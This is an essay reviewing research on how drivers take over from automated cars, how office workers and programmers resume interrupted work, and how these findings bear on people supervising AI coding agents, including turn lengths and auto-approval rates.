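An Israeli experiment, *Interruption Management in the Context of Take-Over-Requests in Conditional Driving Automation* (2022), also started from research on interruptions. Thirty students each completed two simulated drives in which the alerts, the time allowed and the hazards on the road varied. The researchers expected four strategies and observed all of them. Most drivers accepted the request and began to take over at once. The next most common response was to postpone the takeover but look at the road, which resembles the start of an interleaved takeover.

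Sequential switching may therefore be the usual response in some settings, as it was in the texting experiment. On their second drive, the Israeli students took control later and adapted to the time available. The researchers thought that misunderstanding the situation or trusting the car too much had influenced some choices. If drivers learn within two drives how long they can wait, the rates from a first simulator session may be a poor guide to what they would do after owning such a car for a year.

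Other researchers have studied takeovers that are scheduled well in advance, for example because the car will be leaving the freeway. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) identified eight strategies for dividing attention and taking control among 32 participants, who each took over 12 times at freeway exits. Requests that came in several stages of increasing urgency made drivers less likely to alternate between the road and their other activity, and shortened their preparation.

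The staged requests were meant to show drivers how urgent the situation was within a long warning period, so drivers may have needed fewer glances to judge how much time was left. That could explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that longer warnings lead to more interleaving. If so, how often drivers interleave depends on the design of the alert as well as on their habits.

*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) supports part of this. It also describes 32 participants at freeway exits, so it may draw on the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Compared with a single request, a three-stage request (information, a warning, then a command) led drivers to look at the road sooner, take over sooner and understand the situation better beforehand. The improvement was largest among women and among drivers who waited for the command before they began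 to respond.

### From the first look to taking control

The pattern itself matters less for safety than how much of the road drivers had seen by the time they took control. Ch and colleagues did not report orientation time, which is the time between drivers first looking at the driving scene and switching off the automation. However, they did report how long after the request drivers did each of these, so orientation time can be calculated by subtracting the first time from the second.

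| Experiment and pattern | First look | Control | Orientation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting, sequential | 7.26 s | 8.04 s | 0.8 s |
| Texting, interleaved | 1.36 s | 11.87 s | 10.5 s |
| Game, sequential | 10.20 s | 11.80 s | 1.6 s |
| Game, interleaved | 3.40 s | 13.30 s | 9.9 s |

Sequential switchers took control about one to two seconds after they first looked at the road, and interleavers about ten seconds after. These intervals are differences between model estimates. Ch and colleagues did not measure them for each takeover, so they have no published margin of error. The estimates also average over the two time budgets, 10 and 30 seconds. A driver with 10 seconds who first looked up after 1.4 seconds had less than nine left, so the ten-second interval can't describe those takeovers. Interleavers with 30 seconds presumably took longer than ten seconds.

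The contrast is large, even as a rough guide. Sequential switchers must have decided to take over before they had seen the driving situation. The one or two seconds they spent looking at the driving scene may include very little of the road, because Ch and colleagues counted the steering wheel and the instrument panel as part of that scene. A driver who looked down to find the button on the wheel would already have counted as looking at the driving.

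In these experiments, the typical sequential switcher kept their eyes off the driving scene for seven to ten seconds after the request to take over, presumably to carry on with the phone, and then took control almost as soon as they looked up. Interleavers looked up much sooner but took control later than sequential switchers, by nearly four seconds in the texting experiment and 1.5 seconds in the game experiment. A researcher who measured only takeover time would rate the sequential switchers as the better drivers, even though they had seen little of the road before taking control.

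However, nobody assigned these patterns to the participants. A driver who looks up early has more chances to look back down, especially if they have decided to take their time. Early looks and late takeovers may therefore partly explain why a takeover was classified as interleaved. To find out how interleaving affects timing, researchers would have to instruct some drivers to go back and forth and others to switch once.

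### What an empty road can show

Ch and colleagues found no significant difference in driving performance between drivers who had looked at the road for a second or two and those who had ten seconds to orient themselves. They measured how much the car's lane position and speed varied during the 30 seconds after the driver took control. In the texting experiment, lane position varied by 20.4 cm after sequential switches and 19.5 cm after interleaved ones. In the game experiment, the figures were 17 and 18 cm.

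Any difference in lane-keeping is probably too small to matter much. Based on the published statistics for the texting experiment, it probably lies between about 2 cm in favour of sequential switching and 3.5 cm in favour of interleaving, in a lane 3.66 metres wide. The results for speed are less clear. In the texting experiment, speed varied by 3.92 km/h after interleaving and 3.27 km/h after sequential switching, a difference that narrowly missed significance. In the game experiment, there was practically no difference.

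The likely explanation is that the road was so easy. It was straight, the car ahead never changed speed, and there was nobody else on the road. Holding a steady course there takes basic control of the car, which a practised driver recovers quickly, and hardly any situation awareness. Even a driver who had barely looked up had missed very little. A test on such a road can measure whether a person still steers smoothly after a minute on the phone, but not whether they would have spotted a lorry merging from the right, which is where ten seconds of intermittent looking might help. Ch and colleagues make a similar point and expect that the pattern could matter in harder traffic.

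Surroundings may affect how quickly drivers take over. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 licensed drivers take over on simulated highways and urban roads after listening to music, watching videos or summarizing news aloud. Drivers reacted more slowly and reported a higher workload on urban roads, but the urban effect was barely statistically significant, and only 12 people remained in the comparison after invalid data were excluded. Drivers also tended to react more slowly after the news task than after music, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance. They seemed to look back at the road more slowly after the news task too, but the evidence is gaze maps from only three participants. The study did not record whether anyone interleaved, so nobody yet knows whether busy streets make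 drivers interleave more or whether interleaving helps them there.

Drivers' gaze may also be a poor guide to what they are thinking about. *Exploring the Timing of Disengagement From Nondriving Related Tasks in Scheduled Takeovers* (2024) tracked when drivers' eyes, hands and thoughts left another task, and found that their thoughts often left last. A driver who has looked up for the last time and taken the wheel may still be composing a message, even though a measure based only on gaze would count the task as suspended.

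In the same experiment, drivers who stopped the other task before the takeover request did no worse than drivers who had no other task. Those who stopped after the request took over more slowly. Only those who never fully stopped both took over more slowly and drove worse. So whether drivers have stopped the other task by the time they take control may matter more than how many times they went back to it.

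The drivers who stopped their task early had also looked away from it more often, and for longer, during the warning period before the request. Early glances may help people stop what they are doing, but the result is equally consistent with careful drivers both looking up more and stopping sooner.

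## How the time allowed changes a takeover

The second half of premise 1 is that the time allowed affects how soon drivers take control. The students in Nagaraju and colleagues' experiment used about 65% of the time allowed, so doubling it nearly doubled their takeover time. In other experiments, drivers also generally took longer when they had more time, but the increase was usually much smaller.

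### When a takeover ends

Takeover time runs until the driver assumes control, but researchers disagree about when that happens. Some measure up to the moment the driver presses a button or puts a hand on the wheel. Others measure up to the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) use the second definition. They point out that drivers get their hands and feet ready in about the same time whatever the situation, whereas deliberate steering depends on what the driver has understood.

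Drivers take even longer to drive well again. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017) had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. When asked to take over 5 or 10 seconds before a hazard, they took control after 4.1 seconds on average. But many took 20 seconds or more to look at the road ahead as much as drivers normally do, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that a driver might fail to respond to a hazard in the first 15 to 25 seconds after taking control.

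The gaze part of that estimate is probably too high. Schwarz and colleagues calculated the share of time drivers spent looking at the road over a running window of 17 seconds and treated 70% as normal. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who looked up only when taking control, and then never looked away, would still need 12 seconds to reach 70%. The steering measure doesn't have this problem and also suggests a long recovery.

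*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. By most definitions these drivers had taken over, perhaps quickly, but they never got as far as recovering.

### Five seconds or seven

Many takeover experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take control, a figure that goes back to *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, where the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while they did a visual search task on a screen. After about a quarter of an hour, the car in front swerved and revealed an accident in their lane, just as the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the accident, and half had 7. The middle lane was free, but they had to check that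 themselves. A separate group drove the same route manually for comparison.

| Average | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over acted later than drivers given 5, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues found that drivers made their first input after an average of 2.10 seconds when allowed 5 seconds, and 2.89 seconds when allowed 7. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had the other 1.2 or so to avoid the accident.

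Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with less time react faster but worse. With 5 seconds, they braked more often and checked their mirrors less than with 7, and three of them made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But the difference in acceleration between the 5- and 7-second conditions was not significant, and only 28 drivers remained in the analysis. The comparison with manual driving is clearer. Seven seconds was enough to avoid the accident, but drivers coming back from the search task still braked or swerved two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

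### Taking over without an emergency

Most takeovers on a real motorway would be less urgent, such as when the exit is coming up. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take control with no hazard ahead and no time pressure. The drivers had been reading a newspaper or watching the system. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

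*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median takeover took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver had been doing. This compares one experiment with others that used different drivers and simulators, so some of the gap may have other causes. The takeover requests also came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Drivers who knew that another request was due within a minute may have responded faster than someone who had been reading a newspaper for an hour would.

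The slowest drivers matter most to a designer. A 25.7-second takeover was harmless here because the driver had no time limit, but it would have been too slow for a 7-second deadline. Eriksson warned against using lead times from emergency research, such as 7 seconds, for ordinary takeovers.

### What 129 studies show about the size of the effect

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

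The best evidence for the second half of premise 1 is their comparison of conditions within the same experiment, where little except the time budget differed. A longer budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover. Holding a device such as a phone added a similar 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. A statistical model that held the other factors constant gave takeover times of 2.15 seconds for highly urgent takeovers (generally those with 8 seconds or less) and 3.43 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or drivers had at least 15 seconds.

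These averages are too low because they leave out drivers who never responded and so have no takeover time. They also come almost entirely from simulator studies. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that prompted drivers more than once at different moments, so their results provide little evidence about a pre-alert followed by a command, the arrangement Janssen and colleagues recommend.

Experiments that test several budgets show how takeover time changes as the budget keeps growing, which an average of 1.35 seconds can't. Liang and colleagues tabulate these experiments. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and others, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively, to take over. Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no difference in takeover time between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds. Wan and Wu (2018) tested six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, and takeover times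 stayed at roughly 2 to 3 seconds throughout.

Takeover time tends to rise over the first few seconds of extra budget, and in some experiments it then levels off. This is very different from the constant 65% in the twenty-questions experiment, and the wording of the request may be part of the reason. Nagaraju and colleagues' pre-alert described the road ahead and let students decide when to act, whereas a plain command to take over invites an immediate response however much time remains. No experiment has directly compared these two kinds of request over a wide range of budgets. Until one does, the second half of premise 1 holds only for the direction of the effect, and we can't predict when a driver will take over by multiplying the budget by a fixed percentage.

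### How long is too long

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time allowed for a takeover ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the researchers had different aims. Wan and Wu wanted a takeover that was both safe and efficient, and settled on 10 seconds. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older drivers how they felt, and the drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

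A budget can be too long, even though a driver who is ready early could take over early. Liang and colleagues describe several drawbacks. Drivers who get a request long before they can see any reason for it may ignore it as a false alarm. They may also become less alert, or come to rely on always having plenty of time. The takeover also becomes less efficient, both for the driver and for the traffic around them. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows past the time the driver needs, reach a peak and then slowly get worse.

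The first half of that curve has much better support than the second. Liang and colleagues drew it as a qualitative proposal and did not fit it to data. In 8 of the 11 experiments in their table, the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested. Such experiments can show that 7 seconds is better than 4, but not where the improvement stops. The best sign of a decline comes from research on two-stage warnings. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers preferred 7 seconds between the warnings and paid more attention to their other task when the interval was 9 seconds.

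### Fitting the budget to the driver

If some drivers need 2 seconds and others need 20, no fixed time budget will suit everyone. With an adaptive time budget, the car would predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer, which is time left over after the driver has taken control. Liang and colleagues tested how large the buffer should be.

The 57 drivers each took over nine times in a simulator, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. In the hardest version, they had to press a button whenever a blue box appeared where it had been two steps earlier. The car drove itself at 100 km/h. When it was 7 seconds from the scene of a crash in its lane, it beeped three times and showed the message "Please Take Over!" The drivers had to drop the memory task at once, move to the left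 lane, pass the crash and move back, and none of them had an accident.

Every takeover in the experiment had the same 7-second budget. Liang and colleagues worked out the adaptive rule afterwards, in three steps:

1. They measured each takeover time, from the request to the driver's first deliberate input.
2. After each takeover, they asked how much more or less time the driver would have liked, on a scale from −10 to +10 seconds. Adding the answer to 7 gave the preferred budget.
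3. They subtracted the takeover time from the preferred budget, which gave the preferred buffer.

A driver who took 2.5 seconds and wanted 2 more would have a preferred budget of 9 seconds and a preferred buffer of 6.5. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds among the faster takeovers and 5.30 among the slower ones. This gave the rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s, if the prediction is 3 s or less

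time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s, if it is more than 3 s

A driver predicted to need 2 seconds to take over would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 4 would get 9.30. However, the budget drops at the threshold. A prediction of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35, but a prediction of 3.1 gives only 8.40, so the slower driver gets almost a second less. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets (0.86 times the median takeover time, plus 6.14 seconds), which avoids this drop.

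The car must choose the time budget before the driver has done anything, so it has to rely on a prediction. Liang and colleagues leave that prediction to models from earlier work. According to their review, the best-tested inputs are the traffic situation, the automation's settings, and whether the driver's hands and feet are near the controls.

The rule came closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the time drivers said they wanted, with an average error 13% smaller. This is a weak test because drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 might also have done better. The rule also seems to be based on the same answers that Liang and colleagues checked it against, which would favor it. No driver has yet experienced a time budget that changed from one takeover to the next.

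Their finding that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds gave the safest and most comfortable takeovers also has a problem. The budget was fixed at 7 seconds, so the buffer is 7 minus the takeover time, and a driver with a 5-second buffer took over in 2 seconds. Such drivers may have braked more gently because they had more time left, or because they were more skilled or had an easier road. Researchers would have to vary the budget to separate these explanations.

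Traffic had the clearest effect. In denser traffic, drivers felt they had less time, braked harder and steered more sharply. The memory task made them less satisfied and more worried about an accident, but it didn't significantly change whether they felt they had enough time. A car that gave longer notice on busy roads might therefore get much of the benefit without predicting anything about the driver.

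### Preparing, or putting it off

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget with a distinction that Heikki Summala made in 2000 about braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they take the wheel. If takeover times mostly reflect what drivers choose to do, that would help explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though older people react more slowly. Older drivers might also compensate by getting less absorbed in the other task.

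But a driver who chooses to wait isn't necessarily preparing. In the exit takeovers in Schwarz and colleagues' experiment, the car gave 30 seconds' notice in three 10-second stages: information, then a caution, then an urgent alert. A few drivers took control about 7.6 seconds after the first message. The largest group took control after 22.4 seconds on average, 2.4 seconds after the urgent alert, with very little variation. One person took more than 31 seconds. Most of these drivers apparently treated the last alert as the real request. Their takeover times don't show whether they spent the first 20 seconds studying the traffic or answering trivia questions.

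Interleaving also becomes more common with longer time budgets. It combines preparation and delay, because drivers prepare when they look at the road but delay the takeover when they return to the email. The students who began another game of twenty questions after the pre-alert were delaying, at least while they played.

Pampel, Large and colleagues (2019), in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, gave 16 drivers in a simulated car either 5 or 50 seconds' notice of the change of control and did not let them take over before it. The car had been following a traffic jam at 40 mph, and the jam cleared just before the driver took control. After the long notice, drivers sped up sooner and averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph after the short notice. The difference in speed had mostly gone by the end of that minute. The longer notice did not significantly improve lane-keeping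 or change how drivers visually searched the road.

Pampel and colleagues interpret the faster return to motorway speed as a sign that drivers had prepared better. This is plausible, but the drivers may only have felt more confident. Either way, the 45 extra seconds produced a modest, short-lived gain on a road with no hazards.

Other measures would separate preparation from delay better than takeover time does:

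- Eye-tracking before the takeover can show whether drivers looked at the mirrors and the traffic. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, those with 7 seconds did so more, which suggests that they used at least some of the extra time well.
- A log of the other task can show when they last worked on it.
- Researchers can freeze the simulator at the moment of takeover and ask where the other vehicles are.
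- A hazard a few seconds after the takeover can show whether the driver is ready for one.

The last two are the most informative, because a driver can stare at the road while still thinking about a message. Researchers could also fix the moment of takeover, as Pampel and colleagues did, and let only half the drivers keep playing their game until then. If the long notice helped only the drivers who had to stop playing, the benefit would come from preparing rather than from the extra time itself.

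### What a time budget takes for granted

A system can calculate a time budget only if there is a deadline and it can predict when that deadline will arrive. In a car, the deadline is the point where the automation can no longer cope, and the budget is the distance to that point divided by the car's speed. At 100 km/h, a budget of 7 seconds means the car detected the problem from about 194 metres away. If the car slows down, the driver gets more time.

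The request must also come early enough before the deadline to be useful. Gold and colleagues include this in their definition of highly automated driving, in which the system reliably detects its own limits, and they told their drivers that the system was flawless. Schwarz and colleagues also left out cases in which the car fails to issue a request, though they call this failure particularly concerning. But *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars issued the request only about half a second before they left their lane. The fastest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so even drivers that fast would have been too late.

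Finally, the system has to stay safe until the deadline. The simulated cars kept steering and braking competently while their drivers finished a game or looked for the button. Schwarz and colleagues' car would have pulled over by itself if nobody had responded. Liang and colleagues exclude emergencies such as another car suddenly cutting in, because the car then has to act or ask for help immediately, leaving no time to allocate. An AI agent that stops and waits for an answer meets this safety condition, but it has no deadline from which to calculate a time budget.

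## Interruption and resumption in computer work

An email alert, like an agent that stops and waits, sets no deadline. Office workers have been answering such alerts for decades, so their behavior offers a test of premise 2. If interleaving comes from how people switch tasks in general, people should also interleave at a desk, where they have no road to watch.

Much of the driving theory came from studies of computer work, which make up a lot of the interruption research behind the ten stages. Janssen and colleagues added self-interruption because it is common in offices, and one of them, Shamsi Iqbal, had studied interrupted computer users more than a decade earlier. Using driving findings to explain how people supervise AI agents therefore brings some of these ideas back to computer work. Most people who use agents sit at a computer, so desk studies are more direct evidence about them.

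### Between the alert and the switch

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged what 27 Microsoft employees did on their computers over two weeks, or 2,267 hours in all. The software recorded email and instant-message alerts, the window in use, and a few kinds of keystroke, such as full stops, new paragraphs and saves. They counted a switch to the email or messaging program as immediate if it happened within 15 seconds of an alert.

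| | Email | Instant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,747 | 4,487 |
| Immediate switches | 41% | 71% |
| Average delay before the other switches | 7 min 32 s | 8 min 48 s |
| Average time until the person reopened any suspended program | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time to resume the work, after an immediate switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |
| Further time to resume the work, after a delayed switch | 15 min 50 s | 12 min 2 s |

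People who switched immediately took about two seconds, which is too little time to finish much. Those who put off an email completed 1.17 paragraphs a minute while they delayed, up from 0.78 before the alert. They also seemed to paste more often, perhaps because copied text is easy to forget, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Iqbal and Horvitz conclude that people try to leave their work in a state that is easy to resume.

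The paragraph rate of 12.8 a minute for immediate switches to email amounts to less than one paragraph for every two alerts, because it covers only two seconds. Each paragraph may often have been a single press of the Enter key. Iqbal and Horvitz say that people who switched immediately seldom did anything to make resuming easier.

Some of the delayed switches may have been unrelated to the alert. Everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they checked their email habitually, so a seven-minute delay may just have been the time until the next check. Interviewees who answered instant messages faster than email said this was partly because someone was waiting for a reply. An agent may also be waiting, but its user probably feels less social pressure to answer, so email may be the better comparison.

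### Going back and forth without a road

Iqbal and Horvitz couldn't have detected the kind of interleaving that drivers do before a takeover. They treated the first switch to the email program as the moment the person suspended their work, so any switching back and forth between work and email would have come after that moment. Their software also couldn't record a glance at the alert itself, which could show who had written and what about.

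In their log, people changed windows 0.84 times a minute before an alert. While they were putting off an email, the rate fell to 0.69, so they seem to have concentrated on finishing something. When they switched to email immediately, the rate rose to 1.33 during the diversion and 2.34 while they were getting back to work. This last phase, when they changed windows most often, corresponds to the second interleaving period in the driving framework, though some of the switching was probably a search for the right window.

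Direct observation gives clearer examples. For *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*, González and Mark (2004) shadowed 14 analysts, developers and managers at an investment management company for an average of 26 hours each. When two projects had similar deadlines, people sometimes moved back and forth between them. They also broke off briefly, for instance to sign a document, and went straight back to their earlier task. González and Mark did not report how often people alternated this way, so there is no rate to compare with the driving experiments.

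### Finding a place to stop

Drivers who finish an email before taking the wheel are waiting for a natural breakpoint. *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks* (Bailey and Iqbal, 2008) tested whether mental effort drops at such points. The study measured the pupil size of 24 people, because pupils widen with mental effort. Half the participants planned routes and edited documents, and the other half sorted email. Those planning a route read distances and fares off a map, memorized them, typed them into a table, added them up and chose the best option.

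Workload dipped between the larger parts of a task, such as between finishing one route and starting the other. It dipped little or not at all between the smallest steps, such as finding a stretch of road on the map and memorizing its length, so not every pause is a breakpoint.

Even the best pauses gave only brief, partial relief. They lasted about a second or less on average, and participants' pupils were still 8 to 12% wider than at rest. An alert would have to be timed very precisely to arrive during one. That precision isn't needed if people can choose when to respond, which is a reason for an agent to let its requests wait when it safely can.

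Timing still matters when the system chooses the moment. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, interrupted people at points of lowest predicted workload, at points of highest predicted workload, and at random. Interruptions at the low-workload points caused the least annoyance and the shortest resumption lag, the delay between returning to an interrupted task and the first useful action on it. But the tasks in the pupil experiment took only a few minutes and had a fixed order, so the researchers knew where every boundary was. An agent would have to guess its user's breakpoints.

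Recent field data suggest that an AI assistant could sometimes guess well when to interrupt. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional developers an assistant that made 229 unprompted offers to improve their code over five days. Developers took up 52% of the offers that came at a boundary in their work, such as after a commit (saving a set of changes to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task.

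Timing wasn't the only difference, however. Many of the mid-task offers came just after the developer had rejected an edit by the AI, and someone who has just rejected one suggestion may not want another, whatever the timing. *Assistance or Disruption?*, a 2025 study of 398 offers from another coding assistant, reports a similar pattern. Offers at the boundaries between subtasks worked best, while those that appeared when a programmer wrote a comment or selected some code often disrupted the work.

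Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. People alternate between tasks and look for good places to stop even when they aren't driving. But none of these researchers varied how much time people had to respond, so there is no evidence from computer work that people interleave more when they have more time.

### The way back takes minutes

The biggest difference from driving is the time scale. Drivers in the simulators usually took control within half a minute. In Iqbal and Horvitz's log, an email alert led to an average of about 26 minutes away from focused work, including both the diversion and the time taken to return.

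After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume what they had been doing. The average resumption times in the table describe people who came back reasonably soon. They can't include all of the delays over two hours, because those alone would bring the average above 32 minutes.

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, found a similar delay by shadowing 24 office workers, including the 14 from the earlier study. People resumed 77% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, and worked on more than two other things in between. The standard deviation was 55 minutes, so a few very long absences must have raised the average, and most people probably returned sooner.

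People also resumed more of the work they were responsible for on the same day (82%) than of the work where they were only helping someone else (44%). This could matter for agents if users come to think of a delegated task as the agent's job.

Reminders from other people prompted only a tenth of the returns. Those returns came after 62 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unprompted ones. A colleague has no reason to remind someone who is already back at work, so the longer delay doesn't mean that reminders slow people down. Visual reminders may help too. In Iqbal and Horvitz's log, people returned sooner to windows that stayed mostly visible than to those covered by other windows. But people may leave a window visible because they intend to go back to it soon.

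Getting back to the right window is only part of resuming. In *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2011) found that programmers started programming again within a minute in only 10% of sessions. They made an edit without first looking at another part of the code in only 7%.

In an earlier conference version of the paper, Parnin and Rugaber analysed nearly 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session after 15 minutes of inactivity in the programming software. In about 30% of the sessions with any editing, the programmer took more than half an hour to make the first edit.

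For 12 of the programmers, the logs also recorded where they went in the code. They visited an average of seven places before changing anything. In only 17% of sessions, their first change was in the method (a named block of code) they had last edited. In those sessions, they started editing within a minute 35% of the time, so the last edit was a useful cue when it was still relevant. Programmers in the larger group looked first at a list of tasks in 9% of sessions and at a list of errors in 9%, and they checked the history of changes in 4%.

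These delays are upper limits on the time lost to an interruption. The logs don't show whether a programmer was struggling to remember an old task or planning a new one, and reading code is often useful work. Someone who seemed to be away may also have been looking up an answer to the same problem in a browser.

### Interrupting oneself

People often interrupt their own work. In González and Mark's study, 49% of interruptions were self-initiated, most often when someone left their desk to talk to a colleague. So even without alerts, an agent's user would probably check on it from time to time, as people check their email.

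AI tools may encourage more switching. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, compared two years of logs from 400 developers who adopted an AI assistant and 400 who never used one. They counted how often developers returned to their programming software from another window. The monthly count rose by about 6.4 each month among AI users, or roughly 150 over the two years, and fell by about 7.6 each month among non-users, or roughly 180.

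The developers who adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways besides their use of AI, and the logs end in October 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The researchers also surveyed a separate group of 62 developers who used AI, and only about a quarter thought they switched more often than before. People may not notice how much they switch, so a study of how they check on agents should log their behaviour as well as ask about it.

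### Resuming work that someone else has advanced

In nearly all this research, people return to their own work and usually find it as they left it. They mainly have to remember what they were going to do next, and they can prepare for that before they leave. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes. When they came back, some of Iqbal and Horvitz's participants pressed "undo" repeatedly to remind themselves of their last few actions.

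The user of an AI agent returns to work that the agent has advanced. Notes from before the run don't show what the agent did. Pressing "undo" would reverse the agent's actions, which the user may never have seen. Even an accurate memory of a file can be misleading, because the file may have changed since. Driving is the better comparison in this respect, because traffic also keeps moving while the driver is busy.

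The desk studies apply more directly once the user has answered the agent and has to go back to their own report or email. Iqbal and Horvitz measured this kind of return. An approval that takes ten seconds may therefore delay the user's own work by several minutes, especially if it leads them to other distractions.

There are a few hints about how people catch up with other people's work. Parnin and Rugaber found that programmers who looked at the history of changes took longer to start editing, and suggest that these programmers may have been checking what their teammates had done. Programmers returning to their own code use the history only occasionally, but it may be the main way for an agent's user to find out what happened.

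Trust also matters when people take over work from an AI. One developer told Sergeyuk and colleagues that he preferred to take responsibility for his own work, because he had to understand someone else's solution and convince himself that it was correct. Another said of work done by AI, "I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy." People rarely need to check whether their own half-finished work was done honestly and competently before they continue it.

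In Kuo and colleagues' study, developers spent an average of 45 seconds interpreting each of the assistant's well-timed suggestions, which came with an explanation. That is more than four times the roughly ten seconds that interleaving drivers took to orient themselves. These were also small checks, since a suggestion is much smaller than the output of a long run.

The first action after returning is also weaker evidence of understanding when the person is using an agent. A programmer usually can't write the next line until they understand the code again, so the time to the first edit roughly measures how long they take to understand it. But an agent's user can click "approve" without having understood anything, just as a driver can press the button before looking at the road.

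## How people return to an AI agent that has been working alone

Premise 3 depends on people returning to an AI agent much as drivers return to the wheel. Some do, but many never leave the agent, and others come back before it asks for anything.

### Most turns end within a minute

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of Claude Code's turns, where a turn lasts until Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. In the interleaving experiments, the car drove itself for a minute or more at a time, which gave people longer to get absorbed in something else than half of all turns do.

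A few turns are much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. A typical session has about four turns, so an average user would see a turn that long about once in 250 sessions. But one 45-minute turn takes as long as 60 median turns, so long turns make up a much larger share of the agent's working time than of its turns.

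Later figures suggest longer runs, though among different people. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions up to September 2026, and the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so the tools overlap. But the participants were open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and such early adopters may always have let agents run for longer.

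People are also delegating bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent. The share who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Like METR's tests, this figure measures the size of the job, not how long the agent worked on it.

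The consequences of a mistake seem to matter too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on production software usually delegated small tasks that took the agent about a minute or less. One developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes, but only on prototypes.

### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

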